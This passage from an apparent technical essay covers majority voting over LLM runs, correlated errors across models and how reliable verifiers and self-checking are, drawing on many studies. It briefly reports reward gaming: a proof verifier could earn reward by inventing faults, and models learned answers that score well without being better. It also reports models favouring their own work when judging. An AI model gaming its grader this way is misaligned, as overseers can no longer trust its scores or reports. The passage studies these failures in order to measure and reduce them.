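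*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that needs fewer samples. The system keeps sampling answers to a step until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the first k answers agree, the step is finished, so only disputed steps need more.

To find how often the right answer wins, suppose each vote goes to it with probability p and to a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. This is the worst case, because scattered wrong answers are easier to beat. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes of its own, and that particular sequence of votes has probability:

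pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ

Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability becomes:

(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ × pʷ

The first probability is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times the second. Every winning sequence for the right answer has a mirror image of this kind, so the odds that the right answer wins are also (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ to 1. One of the two answers is certain to win eventually, which gives:

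P(right answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

Under these assumptions, only the margin matters, not the total number of votes, so a result of 10 to 7 supports the majority answer exactly as strongly as a result of 3 to 0.

Over s steps, the chance of success is this probability raised to the power s. Meyerson and colleagues applied the rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The formula gives these chances of finishing without an error:

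| Required lead (k) | Accuracy of one vote 0.998 | Accuracy of one vote 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1.5% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.998% | 98.9% |

A small difference in step accuracy determines whether a lead of three votes is enough, but requiring a lead of four makes up for it. At an accuracy of 0.998, the odds that a single vote is right are 499 to 1, so raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong result about 499 times rarer and allows a chain about 499 times as long. If p is the step accuracy, each vote moves the right answer ahead by 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of three takes about 3 ÷ 0.996, or only slightly more than three votes per step.

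### The million-step run

The researchers ran the 20-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with no training in long reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The model completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The prompt contained the strategy, so the run tested whether the model could carry it out. In each call, the model received the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

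Before counting votes, the system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens got the step wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter replies. In one overlong reply, the model treated a disk as movable although another lay on top of it, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

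Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed average accuracy. The larger benefit was fewer shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. They were both wrong on many more steps when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. A malformed reply was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so repairing the format added unreliable votes to the count.

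Several features of the task helped keep errors independent. Every step was small and similar to the others, the right move was easy to work out from the prompt, and no call included the reasoning from earlier calls. To check for independence before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model attempt 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it never failed the same step both times.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In several replies, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The right move eventually won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples, but voting does not guarantee this. If the model had an accuracy of 0.6 on just one of the million steps, requiring a lead of three votes would select the right move only 77% of the time, so the whole run could succeed no more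 often than that. At an accuracy of 0.4, the figure would be 23%. Requiring a larger lead would then lower it further, as it would have for OpenAI's o4-mini on the hardest moves of Checkers Jumping.

### How many votes a set of runs is worth

Survey statisticians have a measure for opinions that are not independent. If each run scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, r is the average correlation between two runs' scores across a set of questions. It is 0 if one run's failure doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always fail together.

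If a single run's score has variance v, the average of m independent runs has variance v ÷ m. For n correlated runs, we also have to count the covariance of every pair, and the variance of their average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

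In Nitarach's example, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 8 ÷ 3.1, or about 2.6 independent votes. As the number of attempts grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. With r at 0.3, even a million attempts are worth only about 3.3 votes.

Separate runs of one model can be correlated across questions, because a question that is hard for one run is hard for all of them. On any one question, the runs are still independent random draws, since no run affects another.

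The effective number measures how much the runs overlap, but it doesn't determine how accurate their vote will be. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each run is right with probability 0.95 on half of them and 0.65 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.80 and r is 0.14, so ten runs are worth 4.4 votes. As runs are added, the vote's accuracy approaches 100%, because each run is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. Another model might have an accuracy of 0.40 on 12% of the questions and 0.86 on the rest. Its average and r are nearly the same, but its vote's accuracy approaches only 88%, because with many runs the majority will be wrong on the other 12%.

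Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate such a ceiling for a more gradual kind of difficulty. In their model, each voter's performance on a question is the sum of a part that all voters share and a private part, both following a bell curve. Adding voters averages out the private parts and leaves the shared one. If each voter is right with probability a, and the correlation between their performances is ρ, the share of errors that remains with unlimited voters is:

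Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) ÷ √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the floor is about 6% when ρ is 0.3 and 12% when it is 0.5. (This ρ is a correlation between underlying performances, not between right and wrong answers, so we can't substitute r for it.)

Making the runs differ more brought little or no improvement when Nitarach tried it on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. He varied the instructions, telling the model to begin with small cases in some attempts and to work backwards or classify the problem first in others. With the original prompt, the model solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 trials, and with mixtures of prompts it solved between 38 and 40. The new instructions also made individual attempts less accurate, which offset any gain from the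 variety. In some of the remaining failures, the model found the right answer in at least one attempt, but a wrong answer won the vote. The competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by the same model included a right answer on about 45 of the problems, although part of the difference from Nitarach's result comes from using 20 attempts instead of eight.

### Panels of different models

Models from different companies are trained differently, so we might expect their errors to be closer to independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

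The average correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

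Some of these items were ambiguous, and a model that sided with a large minority of annotators counted as wrong. This explains only part of the overlap, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, so choosing models from different companies made little difference.

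A panel can even do worse than its best member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Weak members alone don't explain this. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. But when these models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote has no way to find out which one. (An operator who wants to use the best model instead of the panel also needs marked questions, to know which model that is.)

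For two models, we can calculate how often they accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate at which both do so is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found error correlations of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. It measured these with simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. If two models each err 10% of the time, both err together 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 3.3% at a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% at 0.36. Pairing models from different families reduced the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose from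 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates mattered more than their families, so an operator choosing a second model should usually prefer an accurate one to an unrelated one.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes than other models, but when they are wrong, they may still be more likely to repeat the same wrong answer across runs. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) instead used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights (the numbers a network learns in training).

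Each model answered every problem in five tests eight times in each mode. Three tests were open-ended mathematics and two were multiple choice. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, drawn at random, would be the same. For example, if a model wrongly answers 12 three times and 15 twice, 4 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.40.

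Switching reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. On the mathematics tests, the models also gave about half as many distinct answers with reasoning on.

One possible explanation is that reasoning removes the easy mistakes and leaves harder problems, on which any model's errors might coincide. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the other nine all showed a rise, with a median of 0.12. If reasoning made no difference, ten results out of ten in the same direction would happen about once in 1,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the ten comparisons involve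 only two sets of weights. Individually, four of the ten differences could be due to chance.

This should make voting less useful for a reasoning model, but it matters on fewer problems when reasoning is on. How the errors are spread can affect the vote only when fewer than half of the answers are right. On average, that was the case for 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on, and the share fell in all ten comparisons.

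The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for four models without reasoning and 1.1 points for four models with it. But the reasoning models had less room to improve, and voting gave both groups a quarter of the improvement available to them. Among problems where at least one answer was right but most were wrong, the right answer won the vote 14.4% of the time without reasoning and 9.8% with it. We would expect a lower rate with reasoning if shared errors hurt, but there were too few such problems to be sure.

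Giving more weight to confident runs didn't help. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five tests, using signals such as the length of the reasoning and the probability the model assigned to its answer. None of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain vote. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability on the answer was a sign that it was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. After writing a long argument, a model may put a high probability on its conclusion whether or not the argument is good.

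These tests weighted votes rather than discarding them, so they do not contradict the million-step run, where discarding confused replies did reduce shared errors.

### Nine runs out of ten

Suppose nine of ten runs answer yes to a yes-or-no question and the tenth answers no. Based on past results, the operator would give a single run's answer a credence of 0.80. If each run is right with probability 0.8 on every question, independently of the others, and yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the voting rule applies. Yes leads by eight votes, so the odds that yes is right are (0.8 ÷ 0.2)⁸, or 65,536 to 1, and the operator's credence should rise from 0.80 to 0.99998.

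Now suppose that one question in eight is a trap. Each run is right with probability 0.9 on an ordinary question, but on a trap it gives the wrong answer with probability 0.9. A single run is still right 80% of the time:

7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.80

A split of nine to one is equally likely on both kinds of question, so it doesn't help the operator tell them apart. The majority is right if the question is ordinary and wrong if it is a trap, with a negligible chance of the reverse, so credence in the majority answer should be 7/8. It would be the same if a hundred runs split 90 to 10.

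The correlation between errors in this example is 0.44, so the ten runs count as about two independent votes. An operator who knows only the correlation can roughly estimate the credence by shrinking the lead in the same proportion, from 8 votes to 1.6. The odds are then 4 to the power 1.6, or about 9 to 1, which gives a credence of about 0.90. That is slightly too high here, but much closer than the 0.99998 that comes from treating the runs as independent.

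Measured results look more like the case with traps. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in sets of 50 answers to the same question. On GPQA Diamond, the full-size model's answers agreed with each other most, but the model gained least from that agreement. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of such cases.

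| Runs | Credence in the majority answer before seeing the split | After strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent runs, nine agree | 0.98 or more | 0.99998 |
| One question in eight is a trap, nine of ten agree | about 0.87 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% agree (Ding) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, at least 80% agree (Ding) | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Nine models judging sentence pairs, all agree (Kohli) | 0.72 | 0.91 |

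If the members of Kohli's panel had been independent, the last figure would have been about 0.9998. When they disagreed, the panel's verdict was right only 63% of the time, so disagreement was a useful warning, even though agreement was far from proof that the verdict was right.

Current models score far higher on GPQA Diamond than GPT-4.1 did, so an operator shouldn't reuse these numbers and would do better to collect earlier problems on which at least nine of ten runs agreed and mark the answers. If 188 out of 200 were right, 0.94 is a reasonable credence for the next answer of that kind. Adding more identical runs will barely change that figure, but changing something the runs have in common may do more. Ding found that part of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for options in certain positions, which an operator can expose by shuffling the options between runs.

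## What a system learns by checking its own work

A system can check an answer by looking through its work for mistakes, instead of rerunning the problem to see whether the same answer comes up again. If it finds none, it should become more confident in the answer, by an amount that depends mainly on how often the check would have passed a wrong one.

### What a pass is worth

Take the 100-step problem again, with a credence of 0.61 in the answer. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a solution is correct. Suppose one accepts 95% of right answers and catches 80% of wrong ones. Its false pass rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts, is then 20%. The chance that the answer is right and passes is 0.61 × 0.95 = 0.5795, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.078. Bayes' rule gives the credence that a passed answer deserves:

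P(right | passed) = 0.5795 ÷ (0.5795 + 0.078) ≈ 0.88

If the verifier catches only 30% of wrong answers, 0.078 becomes 0.273, and a pass raises the credence only to about 0.68.

The rule is simpler in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the share of right answers the verifier accepts, divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. This factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 for the stronger verifier and 0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.36 for the weaker one. A verifier that accepts everything multiplies the odds by 1, so its approval is no evidence that the answer is right.

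A system can't expect a check to make it more confident on average. The stronger check passes about 66% of answers, in which the system should then have a credence of 0.88, and rejects the rest, in which it should have a credence of 0.09. The average credence is still 0.61, as it was before the check. But the check tends to give right answers higher credences than wrong ones, which improves the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.10. The weaker check improves it only to 0.21.

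Real verifiers differ widely in which errors they make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that a language model judging solutions to MATH-500 problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. In another test, the verifier AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table applies these rates to an answer that starts at 0.61.

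| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Credence after a pass | Credence after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger example | 95% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Weaker example | 95% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.98 | 0.38 |

The two real verifiers would judge about the same share of these answers correctly, 77% and 75%, but a pass from AceMath-7B-RM is much stronger evidence that an answer is right. An operator who knows only a verifier's overall accuracy can't tell how strong that evidence is. Researchers made the wrong solutions in AceMath-7B-RM's test by deliberately corrupting right ones, so real mistakes may be harder for it to spot.

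*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a verifier by its gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's accuracy. The gain is 0.27 for the stronger example and 0.07 for the weaker one. Across 144 pairs of solver and verifier, the gain predicted well how much accuracy improved when the solver drew up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one.

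Redrawing can still improve accuracy much less than the gain suggests. If the solver has a 61% chance of being right on every problem, redrawing until an answer passes raises accuracy to 88%. But if it is always right on 61% of problems and always wrong on the rest, accuracy stays at 61%, because redrawing on the hard problems only produces more wrong answers until the verifier accepts one. An operator who suspects this should set a problem aside when the verifier rejects an answer.

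### Checking twice

Suppose the answer has passed the stronger check once and then passes a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks' errors are independent, the odds rise by another factor of 4.75 and the credence reaches 0.97. If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, it will pass every wrong answer the first one passed, so its approval was certain and the credence stays at 0.88.

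A second check's false pass rate should be measured on wrong answers that have already passed the first. A check might catch 80% of wrong answers in general but accept 90% of those that passed the first check. If it also accepts 95% of right answers, a pass raises the credence only from 0.88 to 0.89.

Repeated checks by one model seem to share many of the same errors, as repeated votes do. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of agent runs, one successful and one failed, and tested whether it scored the successful run higher. A single evaluation ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly, and averaging 16 evaluations raised this to 77.4%. A majority of 16 independent judges, each with 74.7% accuracy, would be right about 98% of the time. Judging by three different criteria helped about as much as repetition, raising accuracy from around 76% to 78.3%.

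### Early attempts at self-correction

In the first years of chatbots, developers often asked a model to review and improve its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, similarly found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produced successful self-correction in general tasks. Some apparent successes used the known right answers to decide when to revise, and others started from needlessly poor first answers. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or after training on many corrections.

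The same check can help a weak solver and harm a strong one. Suppose a check has the error rates of the stronger example, so it rejects 5% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and the model replaces every rejected answer with a different one. A model that is right on 95% of questions spoils 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of its answers and can repair at most 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, so it ends up less accurate even if every repair succeeds. A model that starts at 61% spoils about 3% and can repair up to 31%.

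### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, or because it fails to recognise in its own work a mistake it could recognise elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. The easiest questions were like "What is 1 + 1?", with 3 as the planted answer. Harder ones used false steps in school mathematics problems and mistakes that models had made in earlier research.

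Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of the model's ability to recover that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when a mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If that rate falls from 80% to 28%, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.80 = 65%. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%.

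Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could already correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the example answers used to train ordinary chat models, a typical answer contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, a typical answer contains between 30 and 170. Training one small model on about 5,300 examples from such a collection reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

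Tsui chose the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share of these mistakes the models could have caught. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge, in which case adding a word or moving the mistake elsewhere in the text wouldn't help. Passing a check that catches 10% of wrong answers would raise a credence of 0.61 only to about 0.63.

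### Whose work the model thinks it is

If models find mistakes more easily in other people's messages, they might check their own work better in a new session that contains only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, documentation and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The score combined the share of planted errors the review found with the share of its complaints that pointed to a planted error.

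Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for second reviews in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and a fresh session could easily be due to chance. Song first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but narrowed the claim after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs and that another run's records were unreliable. The results support using a new session for a second review, though even the fresh reviews found only 27% of the planted errors.

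A model's rating of a piece of work can depend on whom the prompt credits for it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then rated selections of this kind on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.9 when the prompt called a selection "your own selection" and 4.5 when it credited "another language model". These averages were almost the same regardless of who had actually made the selection, and all ten models gave higher ratings to selections labeled as their own.

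Without labels, models showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. The researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The task had no right answers, so the experiment shows that the label raises ratings but not that it makes models miss more mistakes.

A model that checks its own answer may repeat the mistake it made in solving the problem, even if it isn't told that the answer is its own. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge answers in a fresh session that didn't reveal their source. The models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. Even if such a verifier accepted every right answer, its approval would raise a credence of 0.61 that an answer is right to only about 0.69.

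Each model was also more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high, after allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% of comparable errors of its own if the odds were 2.3 times as high, and about 90% if they were 8.5 times as high.

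Having the models answer the question again without seeing the first answer didn't solve the problem, because in 79% of cases they repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower test. For example, if the first answer puts a shadow in the left lung and a second attempt puts it in the right, a fresh call to the model reports only which side the shadow is on, without seeing either answer. The system keeps the first answer only if that report supports it. This reduced the false pass rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only answered the question again.

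False passes do more damage when a system uses its own verdicts to decide what to revise. After five rounds of checking and revising, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but had been accepted. At most 5.9% ended up right.

### Finding the first mistake in a long record

To repair a long chain of steps, a system has to find the first mistake. An operator also needs to know where that mistake is to estimate step accuracy, because the error rate changes after that point. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models could find the first mistake. They collected 1,000 records of agents using tools such as web search, and experts labelled all 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong.

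The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it located the first mistake, or recognised that there was none, in only 65.8% of records. The models' accuracy on this second task fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of the records. Part of the drop may arise because long records often come from harder tasks, but length also makes the search harder because there are more steps to check. The models the researchers examined most closely also tended to label wrong steps as helpful, so an operator who relied on them would overestimate the agents' step accuracy.

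Models show the same leniency when they check mathematical proofs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 verifiers on 1,860 proof steps that experts had spent more than 500 hours marking. Leading models of the time had written the proofs for recent olympiad problems. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of right steps and caught only about 14% of wrong ones. GPT-5 did much better, averaging 87% across right and wrong steps.

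### When checking is easier than producing

The person who solved a quadratic equation could check the answer, 16, by substituting it back in, which takes less work than solving the equation. Checking a completed Sudoku is also easier than solving one, since a solver may have to search through many possibilities but a checker only has to look at each row, column and box. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this a computational gap between generating and verifying. It distinguishes this from a factual gap, where a model can recognise a fact that it can't recall, and an aesthetic gap, where a model can recognise quality that it can't produce.

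Lu and colleagues found a corresponding pattern across nine tests. Verifiers achieved larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of general or scientific knowledge. Checking which year a treaty was signed takes the same knowledge as answering the question. Matrix multiplication does have a shortcut for checking, although Lu and colleagues say it has none. You multiply a random column of numbers by the claimed product and by the two original matrices in turn, then compare the results. But a model that doesn't use this shortcut has to redo the whole multiplication. The 100-step problem may be like this, in which case checking the solution by rereading it takes about as many steps as solving the problem and can go wrong at any of them.

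For factual questions, the gap between a model's ability to check an answer and its ability to produce one depends on how often it has seen the fact. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers themselves. When the researchers changed the facts and trained the models further, the models gave the new answers but accepted both the new and the old ones as true, so their acceptance of an answer was no evidence that it was current.

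The benefit of checking depends on whose answers a model checks, as well as on the task. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that checking one's own answers gave the smallest gains, and checking answers from a different family of models gave the largest. Some of this difference may be due to room for improvement. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points by checking its own answers, but there is room for a much larger gain when it checks a weaker solver's. That can't be the whole explanation, because stronger solvers also had higher false pass rates on their own answers and slightly lower ones on answers from other families.

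Reasoning models may gain little from an extra check because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from two older model families. By the time such a model gives its answer, it has corrected most of the mistakes it can easily find, so the remaining ones are mostly those it can't easily find by checking again.

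### Training a model to find its own mistakes

Training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably make it better at checking its solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models, rewarding one for correct solutions and the other only for judging its own solutions correctly. The training examples for judging contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't do well by accepting every solution.

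The smallest model judged 46% of another model's solutions correctly before training. Training it to solve problems left this at 46%, while training it to check solutions raised it to 62%. The difference was smaller for the largest of the three models, which rose from 64% to 69% when trained to solve problems and to 70% when trained to check solutions.

Training the models to check solutions also improved their own solutions. Across six mathematics tests, the versions trained to check solved about as many problems as the versions trained to solve, for example 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest model. They also used fewer tokens, about a quarter as many for the largest model. These models are small by current standards, and the training in checking still relied on known answers to label each solution as right or wrong.

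A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to read and grade proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, November 2025). Experts first graded a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to describe any faults in a proof and grade it, and it received a higher reward the closer its grade was to the experts'.

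Under this reward, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing its faults. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before.

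The researchers also needed a model to write the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they rewarded it for both tasks:

Reward = 0.76 × (verifier's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy of the self-assessment is 1 minus the difference between the model's grade for its own proof and the verifier's grade, with the result multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the criticism. When the meta-verifier's score is 1, the reward for a worthless proof is 0.24 if the model grades it as worthless and 0 if the model gives it full marks. The reward for a perfect proof is 1 if the model gives it full marks and 0.76 if the model grades it as worthless. Accurate grading therefore adds 0.24 in both cases, while writing a perfect proof instead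 of a worthless one adds 0.76.

This reward doesn't train a model to state how confident it is. Suppose the model assigns a 60% chance to its proof deserving a 1 and a 40% chance to it deserving a 0. Claiming a grade of 1 earns 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 on average for the self-assessment, while claiming 0.5 earns only 0.12. Its best choice is therefore to claim a 1, just as it would be at 99% confidence. Under a squared penalty like Brier's, the best claim would be 0.6.

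A model that learns from a verifier's grades may learn to write answers that score well without being better. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which 43% of the improvement in a model's reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers. Shao and colleagues tried to keep the verifier ahead of the model by retraining it on new proofs that were hard to judge. To grade these proofs, they ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human graders entirely.

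For the hardest problems, the final model wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked every one 64 times. It then revised the best ones using the criticisms, until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On the problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

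Passing 64 checks by the same model is weaker evidence than it sounds. The search could produce more than 8,000 proofs of one problem. If all of them were wrong, and one in 1,000 had a flaw the model never detects, about eight would pass any number of checks. The evidence that this rarely happened in these competitions comes from the experts' grades.

### When to stop checking

Many of the steps reasoning models write are checks that change nothing. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps four reasoning models wrote while solving mathematics problems. Often, a third or more of the steps were comments on earlier reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, about half of these comments were rechecks of an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. Comments on earlier reasoning were most common on MATH-500, which was easier than some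 of the other tests.

Checks can be worth running even if they almost always confirm the original result. If 99.5% of steps are correct, even a perfect recheck would confirm 199 out of 200. If one wrong step costs $100, a recheck that catches 80% of mistakes saves up to 0.005 × 0.80 × $100 = $0.40 per step, which is far more than a few hundred tokens cost.

What matters is whether the next check saves more than it costs. Suppose an operator can pay R to have a rejected answer redone correctly, and loses L by using a wrong one. Let w be the current chance that the answer is wrong, d the share of such wrong answers that the next check would catch, and f the share of right answers it would reject. The average saving from the check is:

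w × d × L − (w × d + (1 − w) × f) × R

The first term is the expected loss avoided, and the second is the expected cost of redoing rejected answers. The operator should stop checking when the saving falls below the cost of the check. The table uses the stronger example (d = 0.80 and f = 0.05), with a loss of $100 and a redo cost of $50.

| Checks passed so far | Chance that the answer is wrong | Value of another independent check | Value of a check that misses the same errors |
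|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | $14.08 | $14.08 |
| 1 | 12% | $2.54 | $0 |
| 2 | 3% | $0 | $0 |

If a check costs $1, the operator should run two independent ones. A third would be worthless even if it were free, because the operator would use the answer whatever the result. Even if the answer passed the first two checks and failed the third, it would still have about a 69% chance of being right, so the expected loss from using it would be $31, less than the $50 for redoing it. If the second check would miss the same errors as the first, one check is enough.

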